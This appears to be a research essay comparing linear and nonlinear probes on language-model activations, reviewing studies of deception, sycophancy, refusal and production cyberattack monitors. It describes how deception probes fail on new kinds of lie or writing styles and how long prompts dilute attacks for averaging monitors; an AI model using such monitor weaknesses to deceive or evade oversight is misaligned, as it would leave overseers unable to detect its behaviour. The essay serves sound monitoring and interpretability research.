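$$f(x)=\alpha\,(v_1\cdot x+b_1)(v_2\cdot x+b_2)+w\cdot x+c$$

A probe with one product needs only about 12,000 parameters for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. It can read an XOR of any two directions, and setting v₁ = v₂ lets it read a slab. On a task about agreement between tokens, where a product is a natural fit, it beat a linear probe by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUROC in Pythia language models of several sizes.

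Kernel-based feature learning, which Beaglehole and colleagues applied to language models in 2025, learns which directions matter. It starts with a kernel predictor f based on ordinary distances, then computes the gradient of f at each training activation and averages their outer products:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

The next round measures distances with M, which stretches the directions along which the prediction changes and shrinks the rest. This can find a slab that a difference of means would miss. The gradients on the two sides of a slab point in opposite directions, so they cancel when averaged. Their outer products with themselves don't cancel, because reversing a vector leaves that product unchanged. The first round still uses ordinary distances, so it can miss a signal in one coordinate among thousands, as distance correlation does.

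### Deception

The best direct comparison comes from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, which covers four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In its main dataset, each model answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for false answers. The experimenters trained on 1,200 of the 2,000 answers, tuned on 400 and tested on 400. Their neural probe had 256 hidden units per layer. With at least 1,152 coordinates in every model, a linear probe could have fitted almost any labelling of the 1,200 training examples, so only the test scores are informative:

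| Model | Linear AUROC | Neural AUROC | Linear accuracy | Linear output carries at least (bits, calculated) | Most that any other probe could add (bits, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 98.3% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 | 98.3% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.998 | 98.0% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 98.0% | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The neural probe scored slightly higher than the linear probe in the two smaller models and slightly lower in the two larger ones, so there is no sign of a nonlinear gap. The 0.88-bit estimate comes from 400 test examples, which puts its 95% lower confidence bound at about 0.79 bits, assuming the experimenters did not use the test set to choose the layer.

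The probe seems to detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions, and the probe detected these examples as well as it detected real lies.

The experimenters also trained probes on the first few principal components. One component gave AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, five gave 0.91 to 0.99, and 50 gave at least 0.994. They concluded that deception is not a single direction, but I think the results show only that the useful direction is not the one along which activations vary most.

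A logistic probe on all the coordinates also reads only one direction, and it scored 0.998 or more. Principal components were just as unhelpful in the BlueDot network.

The single direction fails on other kinds of deception. In the 27B model, the probe trained on factual lies had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. Reading a different layer did not help. The activations still carry information about this second kind of deception, because reversing the probe's score raises the AUROC from 0.147 to 0.853, which guarantees at least 0.16 bits on a balanced set. But someone running a monitor without labels for the new kind of deception would have no reason to reverse its score.

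Changes of style caused a similar failure that was simpler to fix. When the 27B model answered in styles such as pirate or slang, its probe did no better than chance. After the experimenters added four styles to the training data, the mean AUROC on four other styles recovered to 0.983. The probe was still linear, so the failure came from narrow training data.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a nonlinear probe transfers better. They trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested on four different kinds of lie. Their quadratic probe added a restricted set of pairwise products to a linear one. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths and Gemma-2-27B at one, with a last row calculated from the others:

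| Kind of lie | Mistral, 20% depth: linear | Quadratic | Mistral, 66% depth: linear | Quadratic | Gemma, 66% depth: linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
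| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Mean distance from 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The linear probe's AUROC is farther from chance (0.5) than the quadratic probe's in all three settings. Averaging the AUROCs would still favour the quadratic probe on Gemma, mainly because it scores 0.54 for denying hazardous knowledge, while the linear probe scores 0.35. The linear probe's score reflects a stronger signal, but with the wrong sign.

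Moustafa and colleagues trained the probes on the activations of single tokens but tested them on the average activation of a whole response, which put the quadratic probe at a disadvantage. The mismatch makes little difference to a linear probe, because its score for the average activation equals the average of its scores for the individual tokens. The quadratic probe had to score inputs unlike those it was trained on, because squaring an average gives a different result from averaging the squares. A fairer test would score each token and then average the scores.

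The same experiment suggests that the main problem was transfer between kinds of lie. The researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, then trained logistic probes on the resulting activations from half of each test set. At the deeper Mistral layer, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 on the other half. The comparison with the probes in the table isn't exact because they used a different token, but a linear probe could detect most of these lies once it was trained on labelled examples of the same kind.

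### Sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In Gemma-3-4B, a linear probe on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) at layer 15 predicted these reversals with 99.6% accuracy.

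That accuracy leaves at most 0.04 bits of information about the label for any other probe to add. The linear probe's output carried at least 0.96 bits if the two classes were equally common, or at least 0.94 if they followed the model's natural behaviour, in which about 40% of initially correct answers flipped. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, so wording such as an apology may have revealed much of the label.

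The researchers also trained neural probes on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Neural probes reached high accuracy on more heads than linear probes did. So individual heads may encode some information about sycophancy nonlinearly, even though a linear probe on the whole layer can read nearly all of it.

Genadi and colleagues then compared the probes for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the behaviour. Gemma's accuracy after the user objected rose from 36.0% to 45.7% with the linear probe's direction, and fell to 32.9% with the neural probe's. (The table's heading calls these figures sycophancy rates, but the accompanying text treats higher values as better.)

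This is weak evidence against steering with nonlinear probes, because the steering direction came from the neural probe's final-layer weights. Those weights apply to the probe's hidden units, whose coordinates have no fixed relation to those of the model's activations. The gradient of the probe's score with respect to the activation would be the natural direction to test.

High probe accuracy did not guarantee good steering for linear probes either. In the main experiment, directions from attention heads cut Gemma's reversal rate from 40.7% to 34.4%, while directions from the residual stream, where probes were much more accurate, left it almost unchanged at 41.2%.

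### Refusal

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) claim in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear. They recorded activations from six small models on harmful and harmless prompts, then compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, which are nonlinear and draw maps that place similar points close together.

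To measure how well the two groups separate, Hildebrandt and colleagues rescale each coordinate and subtract the average distance between the groups from the average distance within a group. A score of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 means very strong separation. The best layers scored −0.40 to −0.51 with principal components, −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. They take the better scores of the nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, as evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

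However, a perfectly linear encoding can produce the same pattern. Suppose harmless prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, and harmful prompts between 1 and 2. One threshold separates them perfectly, but the separation score is only −0.58 because each group is spread out. A method that shrinks each group to a point improves the score to −1, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit and a linear probe remains perfect. The score measures how compact the groups are, and t-SNE and UMAP tend to make groups compact.

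Principal components can also understate linear structure, because they are computed from variation in the activations, without the labels. The experiment did not include a probe, so its scores cannot be converted to bits and do not show whether a nonlinear probe would beat a linear one.

Another problem is that the labels record whether a prompt came from a harmful or a harmless dataset, not whether the model refused. The sub-clusters in the plots may be real, but a behaviour can involve several clusters and still be linearly readable. Hildebrandt and colleagues cite earlier intervention experiments in which altering a single direction turned refusal on or off in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their plots do not contradict that result.

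### Production monitors

Nonlinear probes have a clearer advantage in monitoring, but much of it comes from how they combine tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained the probes below on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on data including attacks hidden in very long prompts. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

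| How the probe scores a token | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear | Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Neural | Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Neural | Attention within short windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

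Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Changing only how a linear probe combines tokens reduced the share of attacks it missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, but produced many false alarms. A neural probe that averaged over the whole prompt still missed most attacks. The table doesn't include a linear probe with attention in short windows, so it can't show how much of the final result depends on nonlinear scoring.

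In tests on 12 public datasets with Gemma-2-9B, the advantage of the best probes depended heavily on the linear baseline. The best probes had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.814 for the researchers' own linear probe and 0.944 for logistic regression from an earlier study on the same datasets. The researchers attribute the difference between the two baselines to training settings tuned for larger probes. The advantage is 0.161 over their own linear probe but only 0.031 over logistic regression. In bits, the lower bound is 0.49 for the best probes and 0.35 for logistic regression, but the difference between two lower bounds is not an estimate of the gap.

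The number of labels can matter as much as the architecture. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. Many publicly available safety datasets were too easy for this because the label could be predicted from the words alone, so Wu and Wei built six datasets of paired examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. For example, a pair might be a true statement and the same statement with one name changed.

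One comparison was between a logistic probe on the last token and a streaming probe that reads every layer at every token and takes the maximum of the smoothed scores. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the streaming probe has 100,352 weights, one for each of the 3,584 coordinates in each of 28 layers. This suggests that the streaming probe also scores each token linearly.

On true and false statements, the streaming probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, approached a floor that fell with the size of the Qwen2.5 model:

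$$E(N)=0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

N is the number of parameters in billions. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, while the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240.

In the 32-billion-parameter model, the streaming probe overtook the last-token probe at about 9,100 labels. The laws, which were fitted only to smaller models, predicted 9,300. A neural probe would probably overtake a linear one in a similar way, because it also has more parameters to fit, but these experiments did not test that.

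The datasets would be a good place to look for a nonlinear gap because, unlike the Gemma 3 deception dataset, they may leave a nonlinear probe plenty of room to improve. Even with a million labels, the streaming probe's error was 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 in the largest. These error rates guarantee only 0.12 and 0.35 bits, respectively.

### Linear probes as a default

The table compares the main options for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. The parameter counts are calculated.

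| Probe | Parameters to fit | Training cost | Transfer to new data | Direction for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | About 4,100 | Low, with one best solution | Poor across kinds of lie, good across styles after varied training | The weight vector |
| Quadratic with one product | About 12,000 | Low, but different starting points can give different probes | A related quadratic probe did no better than logistic regression across kinds of lie | The gradient, which changes with the activation |
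| Neural, one layer of 256 hidden units | About 1 million | Moderate, with several starting points to try | Better for detecting cyberattacks, but mixed with changes in how the probe combines tokens | The gradient, which changes with the activation |
| Kernel with learned features | One coefficient per example, plus the matrix M | High for large datasets, since it compares every pair of examples | Not covered by the studies above | The leading eigenvector of M, with its sign set by the labels |

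A nonlinear encoding may have no single steering direction. In the three-point example, making a reply neutral means increasing X if the reply is hostile and decreasing it if the reply is gushing. This requires a direction that depends on the activation, such as the gradient of a nonlinear probe, rather than a fixed vector.

The reasons to start with a linear probe are mostly practical. It needs few labels, training it gives the same result on every run, and its weights can be tried directly as a steering direction. Nonlinear probes also added little in the best tests of prompted deception and sycophancy. A quadratic probe did no better when linear probes failed on new kinds of lie. When linear probes failed on new writing styles, more varied training data restored most of their performance. Neural probes had lower overall error in detecting cyberattacks, but they also combined tokens differently,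 so nonlinearity may not explain the difference.

The argument against relying on a linear probe is that the tests of deception and sycophancy were easy. When a linear probe is already right 98% of the time, a nonlinear probe can improve on it by at most two percentage points, and Wu and Wei found that linear probes come close to that accuracy on many public safety datasets with only 32 labels. The token-agreement task shows that language models can contain product codes that a linear probe mostly misses. An auditor who trains only a linear probe cannot tell whether information is missing or encoded in this way.

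Fitting a second, nonlinear probe usually takes far less work than running the model and labelling its outputs. For a deployed monitor, a linear probe is a reasonable default if it performs well on realistic data. An auditor who might report that a behaviour is absent from the activations should also fit a quadratic or small neural probe on the same split and publish both cross-entropies.

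## Whether the information belongs to the model or to the probe

A nonlinear probe that predicts a behaviour on new data shows that the activations contain information about it, but not that the model computed it. Suppose an activation has one direction for whether a prompt is in French and another for whether it mentions medicine, and the label is 1 when exactly one of these is true. A neural probe can combine the two features and predict the label perfectly even if the model never combines them. A permutation test and a certificate would both succeed, because the label and the activations are in fact dependent.

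Ten independent yes-or-no features define 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no labels, or about 10³⁰⁸. An activation that records the ten features determines every one of these labels, but no model can have computed them all. A strong decoder can calculate an answer from activations that merely copy the inputs. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the model computed that answer.

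### The data-processing objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the objection to its limit. They studied BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into an activation, and labels such as parts of speech. Let S be the sentence, X the activations of all its words and Y the label. X is a function of S, so by the data-processing inequality X contains at most as much information about Y as S does. If no two sentences have the same activations, S is also a function of X, and the inequality holds in the other direction too:

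$$I(S;Y)\ \ge\ I(X;Y)\ \ge\ I(S;Y)$$

The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network's activations, as long as they differ for different sentences. So mutual information alone can't show what a network has learned, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language rather than about the network.

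Only the second inequality needs the assumption that different inputs produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues defend it by noting that there are far more possible vectors than sentences, but they ignore rounding. An activation with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, while each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits. A single activation therefore can't distinguish all possible prompts of more than about 3,950 tokens. The first inequality still holds with rounding, so for a fixed model the activations never contain more information about a label than the input does.

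### When the label is the model's own behaviour

A part of speech is a fact about the sentence, whereas a refusal results from the model's own computation. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt still determines whether it refuses, so the objection holds in principle. But to predict the refusal from the prompt, a text classifier would have to learn from examples to reproduce what the model does. The last layer is also a special case because the model computes its next token from that layer's activation. The activation must therefore determine the token, which activations from earlier layers at the same position don't necessarily do.

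Language models usually draw each token at random, using probabilities computed from the activations. The randomness in each draw is independent of the prompt, so activations computed before the draw contain no information about that randomness.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time on half of its prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. The refusal label has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the prompt still leaves h(0.2) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Activations computed before the first token is sampled therefore contain at most 0.28 bits about the refusal, and no probe on them can be right more than 80% of the time. An auditor who measured 0.25 bits might report a weak encoding, even though the probe had extracted nearly all the available information. A better target would be each prompt's refusal rate over many samples.

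Once the model starts writing, the random sampling draws affect later activations through the chosen tokens. A probe at the end of the response can then extract the full bit of information about the behaviour, but so can anyone who reads the response. For a single model, the activations never contain more information about a behaviour than the full transcript, which includes the system prompt and any hidden reasoning.

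This limit doesn't apply to a dataset that covers several models, because activations also depend on the weights. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe separated one model's true denial of a hidden goal from another model's false one with an AUROC of 0.995, although the text alone could not reveal the difference.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much of a probe's accuracy might come from the probe's own capacity:

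1. Give each distinct word a random label from the same set as the real labels, and keep that label wherever the word occurs.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the random labels.
3. Subtract its held-out accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang tested this on parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones. A neural probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. With ten hidden units, the neural probe still scored 97.2% on the real labels but only 80.6% on the random ones.

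Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. The French-and-medicine label is a counterexample. A quadratic probe with one product term has too few parameters to memorise thousands of random labels, so it would be highly selective, yet it would still combine the French and medicine features itself. Control tasks would not reveal this computation because they only measure how well a probe memorises.

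Low selectivity isn't conclusive either, because the control score also depends on how clearly the activations identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains labels by prompting the language model. It reached 74.48% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang found a similar effect between layers of ELMo. The first layer gave higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

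Behaviour labels usually apply to whole prompts, which rarely repeat, so they need a different kind of control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The experimenters therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they were detecting more than position. The average difference in AUROC was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

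### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to run, called the online code, they proceed as follows:

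1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, which costs 1 bit each for a binary label.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block. Each label costs −log₂ q(y|x) bits, the same penalty as in cross-entropy.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, roughly doubling the data each time, until Bob has every label.

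The codelength is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels. Suppose that probes on two layers can each eventually encode a label in 0.2 bits, but one needs 100 training labels to get there and the other needs 1,000, and that each label takes 1 bit until then. For 2,000 labels, the codelengths are 480 and 1,200 bits, although the final probes are equally good. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to those needed for the labels, and the two methods gave consistent results.

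They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a larger neural probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Online codelength, real labels (thousand bits) | Online codelength, random labels (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. The codelengths for the two tasks still differed clearly, because the probe needed far more data to learn the random labels.

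Like usable information, codelength depends on the family of probes. A quadratic probe might need only a few dozen labels to learn the French-and-medicine product from a compressed activation, so the code would be short even though the model never computed the product. A short code shows that the relation is simple for that probe. Later layers could probably learn to use a simple relation too, but the codelength doesn't show that they have.

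### Probes built like the model's own parts

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) use the model's architecture to determine the family of probes. To find out how much information a component could extract, they train a probe with exactly the same form as that component from scratch.

They applied this to attention heads, which compute a weight for every pair of words in a sentence. The probe was a new attention head, trained to put high weights on the links of the sentence's grammatical tree. To calculate a tree's probability, they multiplied the weights on its links and divided the result by the sum of such products over all possible trees. In BERT, the probe extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the tree. An untrained network of the same design didn't show this pattern.

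Pimentel and colleagues then examined BERT's own attention heads, without changing their trained weights. None produced attention weights that strongly resembled grammatical trees. A head could extract the tree from BERT's activations, but no individual head in BERT seems to do so. Several heads might extract it together, and the researchers leave open whether BERT uses the information.

For a behaviour such as refusal, a natural choice would be a probe shaped like the model's next feed-forward layer. In a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, that layer typically has more than 10,000 hidden units, compared with 256 in the neural probes for deception. The principle would allow a probe that computes an XOR, because the next layer could compute it too. A probe that included all the remaining layers would be the large kind that Choi and colleagues trained on speech. The principle is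 most restrictive at the last layer, where the model applies only a normalisation and a linear map, so a linear probe is close to the right choice there.

### Text baselines and leftover inputs

The most practical check is to train a classifier on the text with the same labels and split, then compare it with the probe. The text contains at least as much information as one model's activations, so if the probe scores higher, either the model made the information easier to extract or the text classifier was weak.

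Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a version of this comparison in bits in 2020. Let c(X) be a simplified copy of the activation that keeps only what the baseline may use, such as the identity of the word. The gain is

$$I(X;Y)-I(c(X);Y)$$

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In English, the estimated gain in information from using BERT was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. In Basque, the estimate was −0.06 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, so this result shows that estimation errors can be as large as the effect.

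*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compared its probes with a logistic regression on word frequencies. The probes' advantage in AUROC grew from 0.442 in the smallest model to 0.522 in the largest, which the paper interprets as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways further removed from surface features of the text. But for the two larger models, the text baseline scored below 0.5, the level of chance, which exaggerates the advantage. Setting those baselines to 0.5 would reduce the largest advantage to 0.500.

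A more serious problem is that the baseline evidently wasn't given the system prompt. The labels record which system prompt the model received, so a baseline given that prompt could score perfectly, and a probe on the activations could do no better. Word frequencies also can't show whether an answer is true, whereas a capable language model could check it. A fair baseline should be given the same text as the probed model and be about as capable.

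Kalburge and Lengyel propose training another probe to recover the raw inputs as a different check. If it succeeds, the network may have copied the inputs instead of computing anything from them. They applied this check to small networks trained to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy signals. They conclude that such networks mostly recode their inputs, although earlier work had suggested that the networks represent probabilities over the hidden quantity.

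A strict version of this check would reject nearly everything in a language model, because the residual stream carries much of the input forward. Kalburge and Lengyel also describe a weaker standard, under which the inputs may remain as long as a linear readout can recover the computed quantity without them. That standard is useful for XOR labels. If a linear probe can read the French-and-medicine label on balanced data, some earlier layer must have combined the two features, because a linear probe cannot combine them itself. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the model may or may not have combined them. The BlueDot network, for example, had computed country but stored it nonlinearly.

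### Steerable but not decodable

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared what several decoders could read from a model's activations with what an intervention could make the model do. The study covered 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters, for a total of 72 model-task pairs.

For each pair, Nadaf averaged the activations from prompts that included worked examples and subtracted the average from prompts without them. Adding the result, called a function vector, to the activation on a new prompt often made the model perform the task. Nadaf then tested whether three decoders could find the right answer in activations from prompts with no examples and no added vector:

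- The logit lens applies the model's own final step to a middle layer. It normalises the activation and multiplies it by the matrix that normally converts the last activation into a score for every token. It involves no training.
- The tuned lens first rescales and shifts each coordinate to make the activation resemble the last layer's. Nadaf trained it on that resemblance, without using the answers.
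- The neural probe has 1,024 hidden units. Nadaf trained it on the answers and tested it on words that were not in its training set.

Neither lens is a linear probe trained for the task. A lens counted as successful if its ten highest-scoring tokens included the correct one on more than 10% of examples. The neural probe also had to beat a control trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points.

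The logit lens could read 61 of the 72 pairs. The tuned lens alone could read one more, the neural probe alone could read five, and none of the decoders could read the remaining five. (The paper lists first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama model under both the tuned lens and the neural probe, so these counts may be off by one.)

The neural probe's clearest success was identifying first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 0.912. Both lenses scored 0.081, and the probe's shuffled control scored 0.346. The test words were new, so memorising words could not help the control, and it could learn only which letters are common. Ten guesses among 26 equally common letters would be right 38% of the time, so the control did about as well as guessing. Nadaf describes it as a Hewitt and Liang control, but it doesn't measure memorisation as theirs does.

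Nadaf concludes that the models encoded the answers nonlinearly in the five pairs where the neural probe could decode them. The experiment can't show this, because it didn't include a linear probe trained on the answers. A logistic probe might have found the first letter just as well. The logit lens is no substitute, because it misses any direction that the output matrix doesn't use, even if the encoding along that direction is linear.

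The score of 0.912 is still good evidence that the information was present, because the probe had only about 69 training words, too few to learn English spelling from scratch. However, the vector that represents the word at the model's input may already encode its first letter. Training the same probe on that vector would show whether the later layers had added anything.

Some of the other successes depend on very few test words. The capitals task used 90 countries, so the test set had about 18. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the neural probe scored 0.118 on this task and the control scored about 0.01, a difference of roughly two countries.

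The control was most useful for the colours of objects. The neural probe scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models, but the control scored between 0.88 and 0.99, because ten guesses cover most common colours. Without the control, Nadaf would have wrongly counted all six as successes. But three of the five pairs that no decoder could read also involve colour tasks, where such a high control score leaves the probe little or no room to succeed. Counting only each probe's first guess would give a fairer test.

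The two remaining pairs don't show that the information was absent, since a better probe might find it. The answer also doesn't have to be present where the decoders were applied, because even though the function vector acts on the last token, later layers can still use attention to read the original word from its own position and compute the answer.

Nadaf interprets function vectors as instructions to compute an answer rather than as answers themselves, and the order of the layers supports this. For capitals in the base Llama model, adding the vector worked best at around layer 6 on average, while answers could generally be read with the logit lens, where it worked at all, only after layer 20. Successful steering shows that the added vector affects the output, but not that the unsteered model had the answer at that layer, or that it normally produces the answer in the same way.

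### Changing the encoded value

A dependence measure can't show that later layers use the information in X, however large its value or the sample. It also can't distinguish between two labels that always agree in the data. If a model lies whenever it is told to lie and at no other time, its activations have the same dependence on whether it lies as on whether it was told to.

An intervention can provide the missing evidence:

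1. Run the model on an input and record the value that the activation encodes.
2. Change the activation so that the encoded value changes and as little else as possible does.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the behaviour.
4. Repeat with a change of the same size that leaves the encoded value alone.

If the behaviour follows the encoded value and the control change has little effect, later layers depend on that value. With the three-point code, moving X from −1 to 0 should turn a hostile reply neutral, and moving it on to +1 should make the reply gushing. The probability of a neutral reply should therefore rise and then fall, which could not happen if later layers applied only a single threshold to X.

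Changing the encoded information and little else is difficult when natural activations lie on a curve, because a straight path between two of them passes through activations that the model never produces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve formed a loop with the days in order. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, and it also formed a loop.

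Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations matched the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53. These are only correlations, so the researchers then replaced the activation with each of 50 successive points on a path from one day to another and ran the rest of the model each time.

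When the path followed the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order. When the path was a straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The activations they found traced the curve they had fitted at layer 28.

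These experiments show that moving along the curve changes the answer in the expected order, which no dependence measure could establish. However, they don't show that later layers use the curve itself. The straight path may fail only because the model handles unusual activations badly, regardless of what information it uses in typical ones. Layer 28 is also near the output of a 32-layer model, where a close match between activations and answers is less surprising. Testing an earlier layer, with control paths that are equally unusual but keep the encoded day fixed, would help separate these explanations.

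Even a successful intervention doesn't settle which label describes the encoding best, as the edits to Othello-GPT showed.
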